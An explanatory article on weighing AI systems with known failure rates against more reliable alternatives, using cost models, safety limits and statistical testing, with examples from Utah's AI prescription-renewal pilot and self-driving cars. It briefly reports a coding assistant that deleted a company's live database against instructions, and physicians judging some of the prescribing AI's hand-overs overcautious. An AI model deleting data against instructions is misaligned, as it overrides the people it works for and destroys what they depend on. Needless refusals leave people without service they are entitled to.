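# How to choose between an AI system with known failure rates and more reliable alternatives for high-stakes tasks

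## What is being chosen, and the terms needed to choose

An organisation considering an artificial intelligence (AI) system for a task often knows roughly how frequently the system gets that task wrong. This failure rate matters most for high-stakes tasks, where a mistake does serious harm. There may be a more reliable alternative: a person, another machine, some combination of these, or not acting yet. Choosing among these options is partly a problem for reliability engineering, which studies how and how often systems fail, and partly one for human factors research, which studies people working alongside machines.

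A hypothetical agency has to decide 10,000 cases a year. It can use an AI system, which costs €5 a case and gets 2% of cases wrong, or a panel of specialists, which costs €300 a case and gets 1% wrong. Each wrong decision costs €50,000 either way.

On error rates the panel wins, and on price the AI does. Over a year the AI makes 200 wrong decisions and costs €50,000 to run, while the panel makes 100 and costs €3 million. So the agency would pay €2.95 million extra to avoid 100 wrong decisions, and the two percentages do not settle whether that is a good bargain. At €50,000 an error, the money prevents €5 million of harm. At €500 an error it would prevent only €50,000 of harm, and nobody would spend millions on that. (Running cost plus the cost of the errors one should expect is an option's expected cost.)

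### The options

The agency also has more than two ways to proceed. It could:

- let the AI decide every case alone;
- let the alternative, here the panel, decide every case alone;
- let the AI decide most cases and pass single ones to the panel (deferral);
- have a person check each of the AI's decisions before it takes effect (review);
- run two systems in parallel on the same cases and look into their disagreements;
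- wait, and leave the cases undecided for now.

Utah has tried several of these options on one task. Since January 2026 the company Doctronic has used an AI system there to renew prescriptions from a list of about 190 medicines, for $4 each. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes a design in which Doctronic's physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes out, which is review, and check the next 1,000 afterwards. From then on the AI works alone and calls a clinician only when its own rules require it, which is deferral. Patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. The state's Medical Licensing Board favoured waiting and asked in April for the programme to be suspended, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

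Waiting has a failure rate too. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured it in medicine, using 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, plus 1,000 variants. Physicians rated the benefit and harm of the possible actions. The advice of individual AI models carried a potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Inaction was bound to do badly here because a doctor had already seen a reason to ask for help in each case. It would do much better where most cases need no action.

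### The terms

A *failure rate* is the number of failures divided by the exposure, such as the number of cases, for a stated definition of failure and stated conditions. The hypothetical AI made 200 wrong decisions in 10,000 cases, so its failure rate is 2% per case.

The failure rate depends heavily on how failure is defined. TechTarget reports that in the first five months of Utah's data, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information, such as lab results, before the other 9%. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, and physicians thought 31% of these hand-overs were overcautious. If a failure is a renewal that a physician would not yet have signed, the system failed in about 6.5% of all cases. If needless hand-overs also count, the figure is about 15%. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability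 Engineering for AI Systems*, count it as a success when a system that lacks grounds for a conclusion hands the case to a person. That doesn't settle whether needless hand-overs are failures, and Utah's AI office said it welcomed overcaution in a new system.

*Exposure* is the amount of use over which one counts failures, measured in cases, hours or miles. Pan and colleagues illustrate it with self-driving cars on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's cars dropped out of autonomous mode 224 times and those of its competitor Zoox 58 times, but Waymo's cars drove much farther. Waymo had 0.083 such events per 1,000 miles and Zoox had 0.593, about seven times as many.

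*Severity* is how much harm one failure does. A program that misformatted a file and a coding assistant that deleted a company's live database against instructions each failed once, but the second did far more harm. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the database incident.

*Operating conditions* are the inputs, users, tools and surroundings for which somebody measured a failure rate. Doctronic told Utah's regulators that its AI had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 cases. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that those were urgent-care cases, while the Utah pilot renews prescriptions for chronic conditions.

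Two further terms describe the confidence an AI system attaches to its answers. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches actual success. A well-calibrated system is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates the cases a system gets right from those it gets wrong. Rabanser and colleagues measure it by pairing every success with every failure and calculating the share of pairs in which the success had higher confidence.

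A system can have either calibration or discrimination without the other. Suppose the invented AI reported 98% confidence on every one of its 10,000 cases. It would be perfectly calibrated, since it is right 98% of the time, but it would have no discrimination, because its 200 wrong answers would have the same confidence score as its 9,800 right ones. An agency could not use those scores to decide which cases were doubtful enough to pass on.

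### Why "98% accurate" is not enough

The invented AI is 98% accurate. If only 200 of the agency's 10,000 cases call for action, a rule that always answered "no action" would also be 98% accurate, but it would miss all 200. Accuracy combines two kinds of error, taking a wrong action and failing to take a necessary one, which can differ greatly in number and in harm.

Omissions seem to be the main problem in medical advice, making up more than 80% of the severe errors in Wu and colleagues' NOHARM test. *IatroBench* (2026), another such test, scored six models separately for harm from omissions and harm from wrong actions. Mean harm from omissions ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while harm from wrong actions was below 0.5 for four of the models and at most 0.61. The scores came from Opus, an AI model, and an Opus model was also among the six tested, so the physicians' ratings behind NOHARM deserve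 more weight. Still, both tests suggest that checking such a system only for bad recommendations would miss the more common problem.

It also matters whether the AI fails on the same cases each time. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times, take the share of successes *p*, and score the system's consistency on that task as (2*p* − 1)², so a system that always succeeds or always fails on a task scores 1. If the invented AI failed every time on the same 200 cases, its average consistency would be 1. If it instead had a 2% chance of failing on any case, independently on each run, its accuracy would be the same but its consistency would be about 0.92. When the same cases fail every time, the agency can look for what they have in common and send that type of case to the panel. Random failures have no such type to find, though running the AI twice and comparing the answers would expose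 most of them. Real systems do not fail as predictably as in the first example. Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency remained low and that models often failed on a repeat of a task they could solve.

In real tasks, unlike in the invented example, wrong decisions usually differ in severity. Pan and colleagues observe that most failures of AI agents (systems that take actions as well as give answers) are harmless and a few are catastrophic, so the number of failures can be a poor guide to the harm. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for much the same reason. If it were averaged in, a system that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the other 1% would still get a respectable score.

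Finally, the figure holds only for the conditions that produced it, and fairly small differences can change it. Every model Wu and colleagues tested did worse when physicians altered details of a case without changing the right advice. Pan and colleagues want the affected parts of a system retested whenever its model, instructions or tools change, because the earlier evidence may no longer apply.

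The choice depends on how the AI will be used and supervised, even when its failures are fully described. Rabanser and colleagues write that an AI agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. A person who must approve the output before it is used can stop some of the failures.

### The 1951 list

There is an older and simpler way to divide work between people and machines, which is to ask what each does better. Its best-known version comes from a report on the future of American air traffic control by ten psychologists under Paul Fitts of Ohio State University. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, drew up eleven items:

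| People do better at | Machines do better at |
|---|---|
| detecting very faint light or sound | responding fast, and applying great force smoothly |
| perceiving patterns | repetitive, routine work |
| improvising and adapting procedures | holding information briefly, then erasing it |
| storing much for long periods and recalling what is relevant | deduction and computation |
| reasoning from particulars to general rules | doing many things at once |
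| exercising judgment | |

The report was more careful than its reputation as a mere list suggests. It described four possible roles for people, from none in a fully automatic system to primary control with better instruments. It warned that people are poor monitors of automatic machines and proposed that machines monitor people instead. It assumed that one combination of people and machines probably works best for any fixed budget, but it did not pursue the economics. It also qualified the whole comparison by saying that nobody could foresee what future machines would do.

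That hedge was wise, because a list of this kind needs revision each time the machines improve. The table lists judgment on the human side, but when Wu and colleagues asked 101 physicians to write management plans for the study's cases, physicians with AI help scored lower than many AI systems did alone.

Engineers had a deeper objection long before that, and it would hold even if every entry were up to date. The list treats tasks as parcels that one can hand to either side without changing them. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, studied industrial plants in which automatic controls did the normal running and a human operator stood by for trouble. Designers had automated what they could and left the operator an arbitrary collection of whatever remained. The operator lost practice at running the plant, and then had to take over exactly when something unusual had gone wrong and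 the job demanded more skill than usual. Assigning each side what it does best was "no longer sufficient", she wrote, because it ignored how the two work together and how people keep up their skills. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, went further and rejected "who does what" lists altogether, on the ground that automation transforms the human work around it. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".)

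Even so, the list is still used as a starting point. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* begins its history with Fitts, then turns to problems such as automation bias, people's tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it.

Dekker and Woods's objection applies directly to the invented agency, though they may overstate it, since somebody still has to decide who does what. The agency's panel gets 1% wrong when it judges all 10,000 cases. If the AI takes the easy cases and leaves the panel the 500 hardest, the panel will probably get more than 1% of those wrong, and its skills may decline over the years with less practice. The agency therefore needs a new failure rate for the panel in this role instead of the old 1%.

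## Weighing errors, costs and fixed safety limits

Once the agency has a failure rate for each option in the role it would really play, it can put prices and errors on one scale. The simplest case is a straight choice between the invented AI and the panel, with one of them judging all 10,000 cases, so that the panel's 1% still applies. The expected cost of a case is

expected cost = running cost + error rate × cost of an error

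and the rule is to choose the option with the lowest result. For the AI that is €5 + 2% × €50,000 = €1,005. For the panel it is €300 + 1% × €50,000 = €800. The panel costs sixty times as much to run and still saves the agency €205 a case, or €2.05 million a year. Leaving cases undecided belongs in the same comparison, with no running cost but with whatever harm the delay does.

Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, use this kind of sum to work out when an AI agent is worth having in place of a chat assistant, and they count the user's time and interruptions among the running costs. Setting the two expected costs equal gives a *break-even point*, the error cost or error rate at which the options come out the same. To find the break-even error cost, one divides the difference in price by the difference in error rates:

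(€300 − €5) ÷ (2% − 1%) = €29,500

If an error costs less than that, the AI is cheaper. It is also cheaper if errors still cost €50,000 but its error rate drops below 1.59%, because €5 + 1.59% × €50,000 = €800. At 1.5%, for instance, the AI would cost €755 a case but make 150 wrong decisions a year to the panel's 100, so the agency would knowingly be choosing the less reliable option.

Break-even points are useful because hardly anyone knows what an error costs to the nearest thousand euros. The agency only has to know whether an error costs more or less than €29,500. If its estimates run from €40,000 to €100,000, the panel is the better choice across the whole range, and a more precise estimate wouldn't change that. The error rates are uncertain estimates too. If the range includes the break-even point, Alpay and Alpay recommend using a low estimate of the failure cost when deciding whether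 to pay for the more reliable system. This guards against overspending, but an agency more worried about harm would use a high estimate.

The cost of an error also varies from case to case. Suppose a wrong decision costs €10,000 in half of the agency's cases and €90,000 in the other half, and the agency can tell which are which. The average cost of an error is still €50,000. If the AI handles the €10,000 cases at €205 each and the panel handles the €90,000 cases at €1,200 each, the average is €702.50 per case. This is less than the €800 per case of using the panel for everything, provided that the AI and the panel keep their usual error rates on the cases they handle.

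The running cost should include everything the option needs. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026) builds a similar comparison into a model of a whole organisation, in which AI replaces an employee when its risk-adjusted cost is lower. The model separates the one-off cost of training an AI from the small cost of each use, and adds the risks of unreliability, regulatory trouble and lost reputation. The invented AI's €5 would be badly misleading if it left out, say, €1 million a year for testing and monitoring. That would add €100 per case at 10,000 cases a year, though only €1 per case at a million.

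Some errors do harm that has no market price. Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), still needs a monetary value for preventing a death when it compares safety measures. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* gives about £1 million in 2001 money, taken from the appraisal of road schemes, and higher values for risks that people are especially averse to. HSE stresses that this is not the value society or a court would put on a particular person's life. An agency that refuses to name a figure still implies one whenever it rejects a safer option as too expensive.

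### Misses and false alarms

A single error cost works only if all errors cost about the same. Often failing to take a necessary action (a miss) does far more harm than taking a needless one (a false alarm). The rule then needs a term for each:

expected cost = running cost + share of cases missed × cost of a miss + share of false alarms × cost of a false alarm

Suppose two hypothetical tools screen the same 1,000 cases, of which 100 need action. A miss costs €9,000 and a false alarm costs €1,000.

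| | Misses | False alarms | Error rate | Cost of errors | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 10 | 90 | 10% | €180,000 | 0.080 |
| Tool B | 30 | 20 | 5% | €290,000 | 0.068 |
| Act on every case | 0 | 900 | 90% | €900,000 | 0 |
| Act on no case | 100 | 0 | 10% | €900,000 | 0 |

Tool B has half the error rate of tool A, but its errors cost €110,000 more. Choosing A means 70 more false alarms but 20 fewer misses, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than 3.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

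The last column comes from decision curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006 to judge medical tests and prediction models. Doctors can seldom quantify the harm of a missed cancer or a needless biopsy, but they can more easily say how likely cancer would have to be before they ordered a biopsy. That threshold implies the ratio of the two harms. Someone who would act at a 10% risk accepts nine false alarms for each true case, which means treating a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives the example of a miss that is four times as bad, which sets the threshold at 1 ÷ (4 + 1) = 20%.

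If *p* is the threshold and *n* the number of cases, the formula, as in *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis*, is

net benefit = true positives ÷ *n* − false positives ÷ *n* × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

True positives are the cases in which the tool rightly called for action, and false positives are its false alarms. Tool A scores 90 ÷ 1,000 − 90 ÷ 1,000 × 1/9 = 0.08, which is as good as finding 80 of the 100 true cases with no false alarms. The formula is the cost-weighted rule in different units. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* derives it by taking the profit from all true positives, subtracting the loss from all false positives and dividing by the profit from one true positive. Multiplying the score by €9,000 converts it back to money. The gap between the tools is then €110 a case, so A is the better buy unless it costs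 at least €110 a case more to run.

People disagree about the right threshold, so analysts usually plot net benefit over a range of them. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* (2026) does this for software that screens for opioid misuse, with thresholds from 5% to 50%. A classifier adds value there only if it beats both treating everybody and treating nobody. (A threshold can also settle single cases, if the AI's stated confidence is well calibrated.)

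One of the two error rates may be invisible. MacIver's *There's no single error rate* gives the example of a car maker's final inspection. The maker hears about the unsafe cars it passed, because they break down, but it never learns which of the scrapped cars were safe. Stricter inspection usually trades one error for the other, so a low rate of visible errors may come with a high rate of hidden ones.

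### Rare disasters and failures that come together

Ordinary errors may also add less to the expected cost than rare, severe ones. Suppose the invented AI has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a €50 million loss in each case, and the panel has no such chance. This adds €50 million ÷ 100,000 = €500 to the AI's expected cost per case, bringing it to €1,505.

The earlier break-even points no longer hold. The AI now costs €505 a case before ordinary errors are counted, so the panel is cheaper even if those errors cost nothing. If each error costs €50,000, the AI is cheaper only if its error rate is below 0.59%, which is clearly lower than the panel's. Yet at 10,000 cases a year, the disaster would happen only about once a decade. In most years the AI's recorded cost would be €1,005 a case, and a manager who relied on that figure would miss a third of the true expected cost.

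Even without such a disaster, it matters whether errors occur independently or all at once. If the AI has an independent 2% chance of error in each of the year's 10,000 cases, the agency will see roughly 170 to 230 errors in almost any year. Suppose instead that the AI makes no errors in a normal year, but each year has a 2% chance of a faulty update that makes it decide all 10,000 cases wrongly. It still averages 200 errors a year, and at a constant €50,000 per error, the expected cost is still €10 million.

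However, the cost per error would probably rise with the number of errors. An agency can reopen 200 files with its normal staff, but not 10,000. If every error beyond the first 300 in a year cost €100,000, the steady AI's errors would still cost €10 million a year, while the other's would cost an average of €19.7 million. This calculation does not depend on the agency's attitude to risk.

Another factor is risk aversion, which means giving a large loss more weight than its size alone would justify, for instance because the agency could not survive it. If the agency weighted a year with *n* errors as *n*^1.2 instead of *n*, the steady AI would score about 577 and the AI with the rare fault about 1,262, more than twice as bad. The exponent is arbitrary, but risk aversion is common. HSE holds that society minds one accident that kills ten people more than ten accidents that kill one each. It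 therefore suggests a strict limit for a major industrial site of no more than one accident with 50 or more deaths per 5,000 years.

This matters for AI because identical copies often do the work of many separate people. Human drivers make many mistakes, but they rarely all make the same one at the same time. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, observe that putting the same computer driver in every car lets the whole fleet learn together but also means it can all fail at once. They mention a bad software update, a power cut that darkens traffic signals and an overloaded phone network as possible causes.

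### Fixed limits

The approaches so far put a price on every error. MacIver describes another approach, which is to decide how much of one kind of error is acceptable and then do as well as possible on everything else. One example is a *fixed limit*, a failure rate that no option may exceed, whatever the savings.

The strictest well-known limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. It appears in FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the current guidance of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on the safety of aircraft systems, as the end of a scale:

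| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | slightly more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | much more work for the crew, possible injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion |

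The last figure applies separately to each catastrophic failure condition, meaning each way the aircraft's systems could fail and cause a catastrophe, though people tend to quote it as a limit on crashes. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, regulators wanted less than one such accident in 10 million hours from all systems together and assumed about 100 failure conditions, so they allowed each a hundredth of the total. The FAA adds that the figures are not goals for accident rates and that a calculation alone is not enough, especially when experience shows that the failure can happen. It also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe. If a single wrong output from an AI could bring down an aircraft, the AI would break this rule however rarely it was wrong.

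Factories and chemical plants use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdowns, which has four safety integrity levels. For a function that is rarely needed, level 1 allows it to fail between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 times it is used. Each further level is ten times stricter, up to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 at level 4. By these numbers alone, both the invented AI and the panel would be in the weakest band. The appropriate level depends on how much risk the function must remove to make the remaining risk tolerable. The 61508 Association's *Legacy Systems Basic Principles for Safety* (2009) leaves it to an organisation's management to define its tolerable risk.

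British law instead requires employers to reduce risks to a level that is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The leading case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), concerned the roof and sides of a road in a mine. The Court of Appeal held that an owner could leave out a safety measure only if the money, time or trouble it required was grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. HSE concludes from this that an employer's inability to pay is irrelevant. It also concludes that if several options pass the test, the employer should take the one that leaves the least risk, even when a somewhat riskier one is much cheaper. HSE has no formula for how large a gross disproportion must be, but says it should be larger where the risk is greater.

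HSE combines this test with outer limits. It regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, as unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances. It would not usually ask for further reductions below 1 in a million, and ALARP applies in between. For major chemical sites, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* tells inspectors that a risk above the upper limit calls for action "almost irrespective of cost". But HSE admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". Even in construction, the risk of death in 1999/2000 was about 1 in 21,000 a year, so nearly all decisions in practice depend on the ALARP test.

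The limit that comes up most often for AI is that it should be at least as safe as whatever it replaces. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving adopted a version of it in 2017. Its wording, which Koopman and Widen quote, is a little stricter than the usual summary, since it demands "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". Equal safety would not do. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out a weakness: manufacturers may make their cars only as safe as the standard requires, when they could have made them safer. (RAND is an American policy research institute.)

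Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, raises another objection, that an average can hide who gets hurt. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines that automation cuts American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that all 10,000 victims are children hit by speeding robot cars on school crossings. He expects no real outcome to be so stark. He proposes separate limits, among them no worse than human drivers overall, no substantial extra risk for any identifiable group and no unjustified breaches of traffic law. A car must meet them all, and doing better than required on one does not make up for falling short on another.

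### Where limits and cost-weighing disagree

For the invented agency, both approaches at first lead to choosing the panel, which has the lower expected cost and the lower error rate. If the AI's error rate falls to between 1% and 1.59%, the agency should switch to the AI based on expected cost, but keep the panel under the "at least as safe" rule.

ALARP departs from the expected-cost rule over a different range of error costs. Keeping the panel costs €295 more per case and prevents one error per 100 cases. If an error cost €10,000, the benefit would be €100 per case, and the agency would choose the AI under the expected-cost rule. But if "grossly disproportionate" meant more than three times the benefit (an invented factor, since HSE names none), the agency would have to keep the panel, because €295 is just under €300. The break-even error cost would fall from €29,500 to about €9,800. ALARP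 in this form still weighs costs, but it gives extra weight to safety.

A limit can also be too lenient. If the limit were 3%, the hypothetical AI would pass with its 2% error rate. An agency that looked only at the limit could then save money on the panel while causing €5 million more harm a year.

The best argument for limits is that the people harmed by errors don't share in the savings. At 1.5%, the AI saves the agency €2.95 million a year in running costs, and 50 more people get a wrong decision. Adding these together treats those people as if they had shared in the saving. HSE says limits rest on the view that everybody has an unconditional right to some level of protection, and it notes that weighing costs alone puts no upper bound on the risk to any one person. Limits are also practical because an outsider can check an error rate more easily than an organisation's own estimate of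 what its errors cost, which the organisation has every reason to keep low.

However, a fixed limit can waste money that would have prevented more harm elsewhere. In the same example, the panel spends €59,000 to avoid each error, but an error does only €50,000 of harm. HSE also reports the complaint that limits push regulators to assume the worst case, and so to seek benefits at disproportionate cost. The argument about wasted money is much weaker if the savings would disappear into a general budget than if the agency would spend them on faster decisions for the same people, who might well then prefer the AI. When HSE assesses railway safety, it does not count other uses of the money at all, and leaves it to the government to decide whether the health service could do more good with it.

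HSE's way of combining the two also seems the most sensible for the agency. HSE first rules out any option above the limit, then compares the costs of those that remain, with some bias towards safety. The limit should apply to every option, including the panel and leaving cases undecided, because applying it only to the AI can lead the agency to choose an alternative that does more harm.

### Deploying now or waiting

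That danger is greatest when an AI is already slightly better than the alternative and likely to become much better. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND studied this for self-driving cars, using a model of American road deaths. Of the 500 scenarios they ran, RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two:

| | Early release | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
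| Safety at that point | 10% safer than the average human driver | nearly perfect |
| Cars become nearly perfect (about 90% safer) | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths than early release. Early release saved more lives in most of the 500 scenarios in the short term, and in all of them in the long term.

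Much of this follows from the assumptions. The early cars are safer than people from their first day, so they save lives on most of the miles they take over, and waiting gives up 20 years of those savings. Waiting could save more lives only if it made the later cars spread or improve much faster. The early cars also become nearly perfect five years sooner, on the theory that they learn from the miles they drive. Kalra and Groves (2017) state in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the model does not predict how quickly people will adopt the cars or how quickly the cars will improve, and that users enter their own hypotheses about both. So the agreement among 500 scenarios shows that the result holds under many different guesses, but it is not evidence that cars learn this way. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle developer, and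 stated that he had no influence on the work.

Kalra said the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than human drivers and nearly perfect, and she did not conclude that a 10% advantage is enough. She said a crash could cause a backlash that stops the whole industry, which might lead to more deaths than anything else. Public tolerance may be low. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 survey study by Liu and colleagues in which people found a self-driving car tolerable if it was four or five times as safe as a human driver, and broadly acceptable only if it was about a hundred times as safe.

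Koopman and Widen's more serious reply is that nobody could tell whether a new car was 10% safer. American drivers cause about one death in 74 million miles, and each robotaxi company had driven perhaps one to three million miles when Koopman and Widen wrote. A car that a company believes is slightly safer may be more dangerous. Releasing it early would then shift risk from future road users, who get the improved cars, to present ones. Koopman and Widen consider this ethically controversial and ask how much to discount distant benefits that may never arrive. This seems to be the strongest argument against early release, but it weakens as the measured safety advantage grows.

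The invented agency is in a worse position than RAND's motorists because its AI starts out less reliable than the panel. Suppose that two years of early use would bring the AI's error rate down to 0.5% one year sooner. Those two years cost €4.1 million more than using the panel, but the extra year with the better AI saves €5.45 million, for a net saving of €1.35 million. However, early use also causes 200 additional wrong decisions at the start and prevents only 50 later, and most of the €5.45 million is money saved on the panel.

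The agency may be able to let the AI learn without causing the harm. It could leave the decisions to the panel for those two years and run the AI on the same cases without acting on its answers. Running the AI would cost €5 a case, or €100,000 in total. This works if the AI can learn as much from the panel's decisions as from its own. It is harder with a self-driving car, because when the AI isn't steering, there is no record of what its steering would have led to.

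## How well a failure rate can be known

So far the invented agency has known its error rates exactly. In practice it would have to estimate them, usually by running the AI on cases whose right answers it already knows and counting the mistakes.

Suppose the AI gets 20 of 1,000 test cases wrong. The observed rate is 2%, but an AI with a somewhat higher or lower true rate could easily produce the same count. A 95% *confidence interval* is the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, and here it runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%. If the true rate were below 1.2%, the chance of 20 or more errors would be less than 2.5%, and if it were above 3.1%, the chance of 20 or fewer would also be less than 2.5%.

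The break-even rate of 1.59% lies inside that interval, so the test does not show which option costs less. At 1.2% the AI would cost €605 a case, less than the panel's €800, but at 3.1% it would cost €1,555. The panel's 1% is also an estimate. If it rests on 10 errors in 1,000 cases, its interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

Since 2% is still the agency's best estimate of the AI's error rate, it should keep the panel for now. If it considered every error rate equally likely before the test, there is now about a one-in-eight chance that the AI is the cheaper option. The saving would probably be small, so knowing for certain which option is cheaper is worth a little over €100,000 a year. If the AI kept making errors at 2%, the interval would no longer include the break-even point after about 4,500 cases in total. The agency could collect the remaining 3,500 by running the AI alongside the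 panel on real cases, which would take about four months and cost only €17,500 because the panel is deciding those cases anyway. Paying the panel to decide 3,500 extra cases just for the test would cost more than €1 million, which is hardly worth it.

That cheaper test treats the panel's decisions as correct, but 1% of them are wrong. If the decisions are yes-or-no and the errors are independent, an AI that is wrong in 2% of cases will disagree with the panel in about 3%. Other specialists could review the disagreements, of which there would be only about 105. Their review would still miss cases that the AI and the panel both get wrong.

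An agency that starts with no figures for either option needs a larger test. The usual formula gives the number of cases for each option:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (2% × 98% + 1% × 99%) ÷ (2% − 1%)² ≈ 2,300

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The agency would need far more cases to compare lower rates, about 235,000 for each option to tell 0.02% from 0.01%.

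All these figures assume that the agency drew its test cases at random and that the errors are independent. Errors are not independent for the AI with a 2% yearly chance of a disastrous update. Ten good years would include 100,000 correct decisions but only ten chances for a bad update, so that record would be compatible with a yearly chance as high as 26%.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

A test without any failures does not show a failure rate of zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean record, one sets this equal to 0.05 and takes logarithms:

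*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*, which is called the *rule of three*. Having no failures in 100 cases supports a claim that the failure rate is at most 3%, and having none in 1,000 cases lowers that limit to 0.3%.

To support the claim that the AI causes a €50 million disaster in at most 1 in 100,000 cases, the agency would need 300,000 cases without one, or 30 years of work. A single disaster in that time would raise the requirement to about 474,000 cases. An AI whose true rate was 1 in 100,000 would have only a 5% chance of getting through 300,000 cases without a disaster, and an AI ten times safer would still have about a 25% chance of causing at least one.

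Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, did this sum for self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than people would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years. Less severe outcomes are much easier to study because they are more common, and 3.9 million miles without an injury would match the human injury rate. (Waymo's driverless cars have since covered well over 100 million miles.)

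The FAA's limit for aircraft systems of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take three billion failure-free hours to support, or about 342 years of continuous running for a thousand copies. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that nobody can demonstrate rates below about one failure in 10 million hours by testing software. They also considered two ways around this problem. Extrapolating from the falling number of faults found during debugging does not avoid it, because checking the extrapolation at such low rates takes just as much testing. Running several versions of a program together and multiplying their failure rates assumes that the versions fail independently, which is also infeasible to show with the necessary precision. Aviation standards therefore prescribe how to develop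 and check critical software instead of requiring a measured failure rate.

### Evidence from outside the test

These calculations start from no knowledge of the system, but engineers usually know something about it. They may have analysed its design, proved parts of it correct or watched earlier versions for years. Bayesian statistics can combine such prior evidence with test results, but the answer then depends on how strongly one believed in the system beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that a clean record adds little when the prior belief is vague, because a system that has run for a year without failing then has only about an even chance of running for another year without failing.

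Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini and colleagues at City, University of London later developed *conservative Bayesian inference*, which asks for much less than a full statement of prior belief. The agency might only say that it is 90% sure, from design analysis, that the disaster rate is at most 1 in a million. The method then assumes the least favourable belief consistent with that statement. It puts the 90% at exactly 1 in a million and the other 10% just above the 1-in-100,000 limit, where a dangerous system would be most likely to survive the test. After *n* clean cases, the odds that the AI meets the limit are at least

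(0.9 ÷ 0.1) × *e*^(*n* × (0.00001 − 0.000001))

Being 95% sure means odds of 19 to 1, which the formula reaches at about 83,000 cases instead of 300,000. If the agency had started only 50% sure, it would need about 327,000, more than the rule of three requires with no prior evidence. A single failure can make the argument fail altogether, because the least favourable belief is then that the system was either perfect or too dangerous, and the failure rules out perfect. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), which applied the method to self-driving cars, therefore added a lower limit on the failure rate of any real car.

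The method works best when prior evidence is strong, but for most AI systems it is weak. An engineer can inspect the logic of a simple emergency shutdown and give reasons for being 90% sure of it. The same confidence in a large language model is much harder to justify, because nobody can yet derive its behaviour from its internal workings.

### Repeating and varying the test

Testers can still learn more from a limited number of tasks by running each one several times and changing the conditions. Rabanser and colleagues did this with their 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the AI can issue refunds and change bookings. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks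 because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

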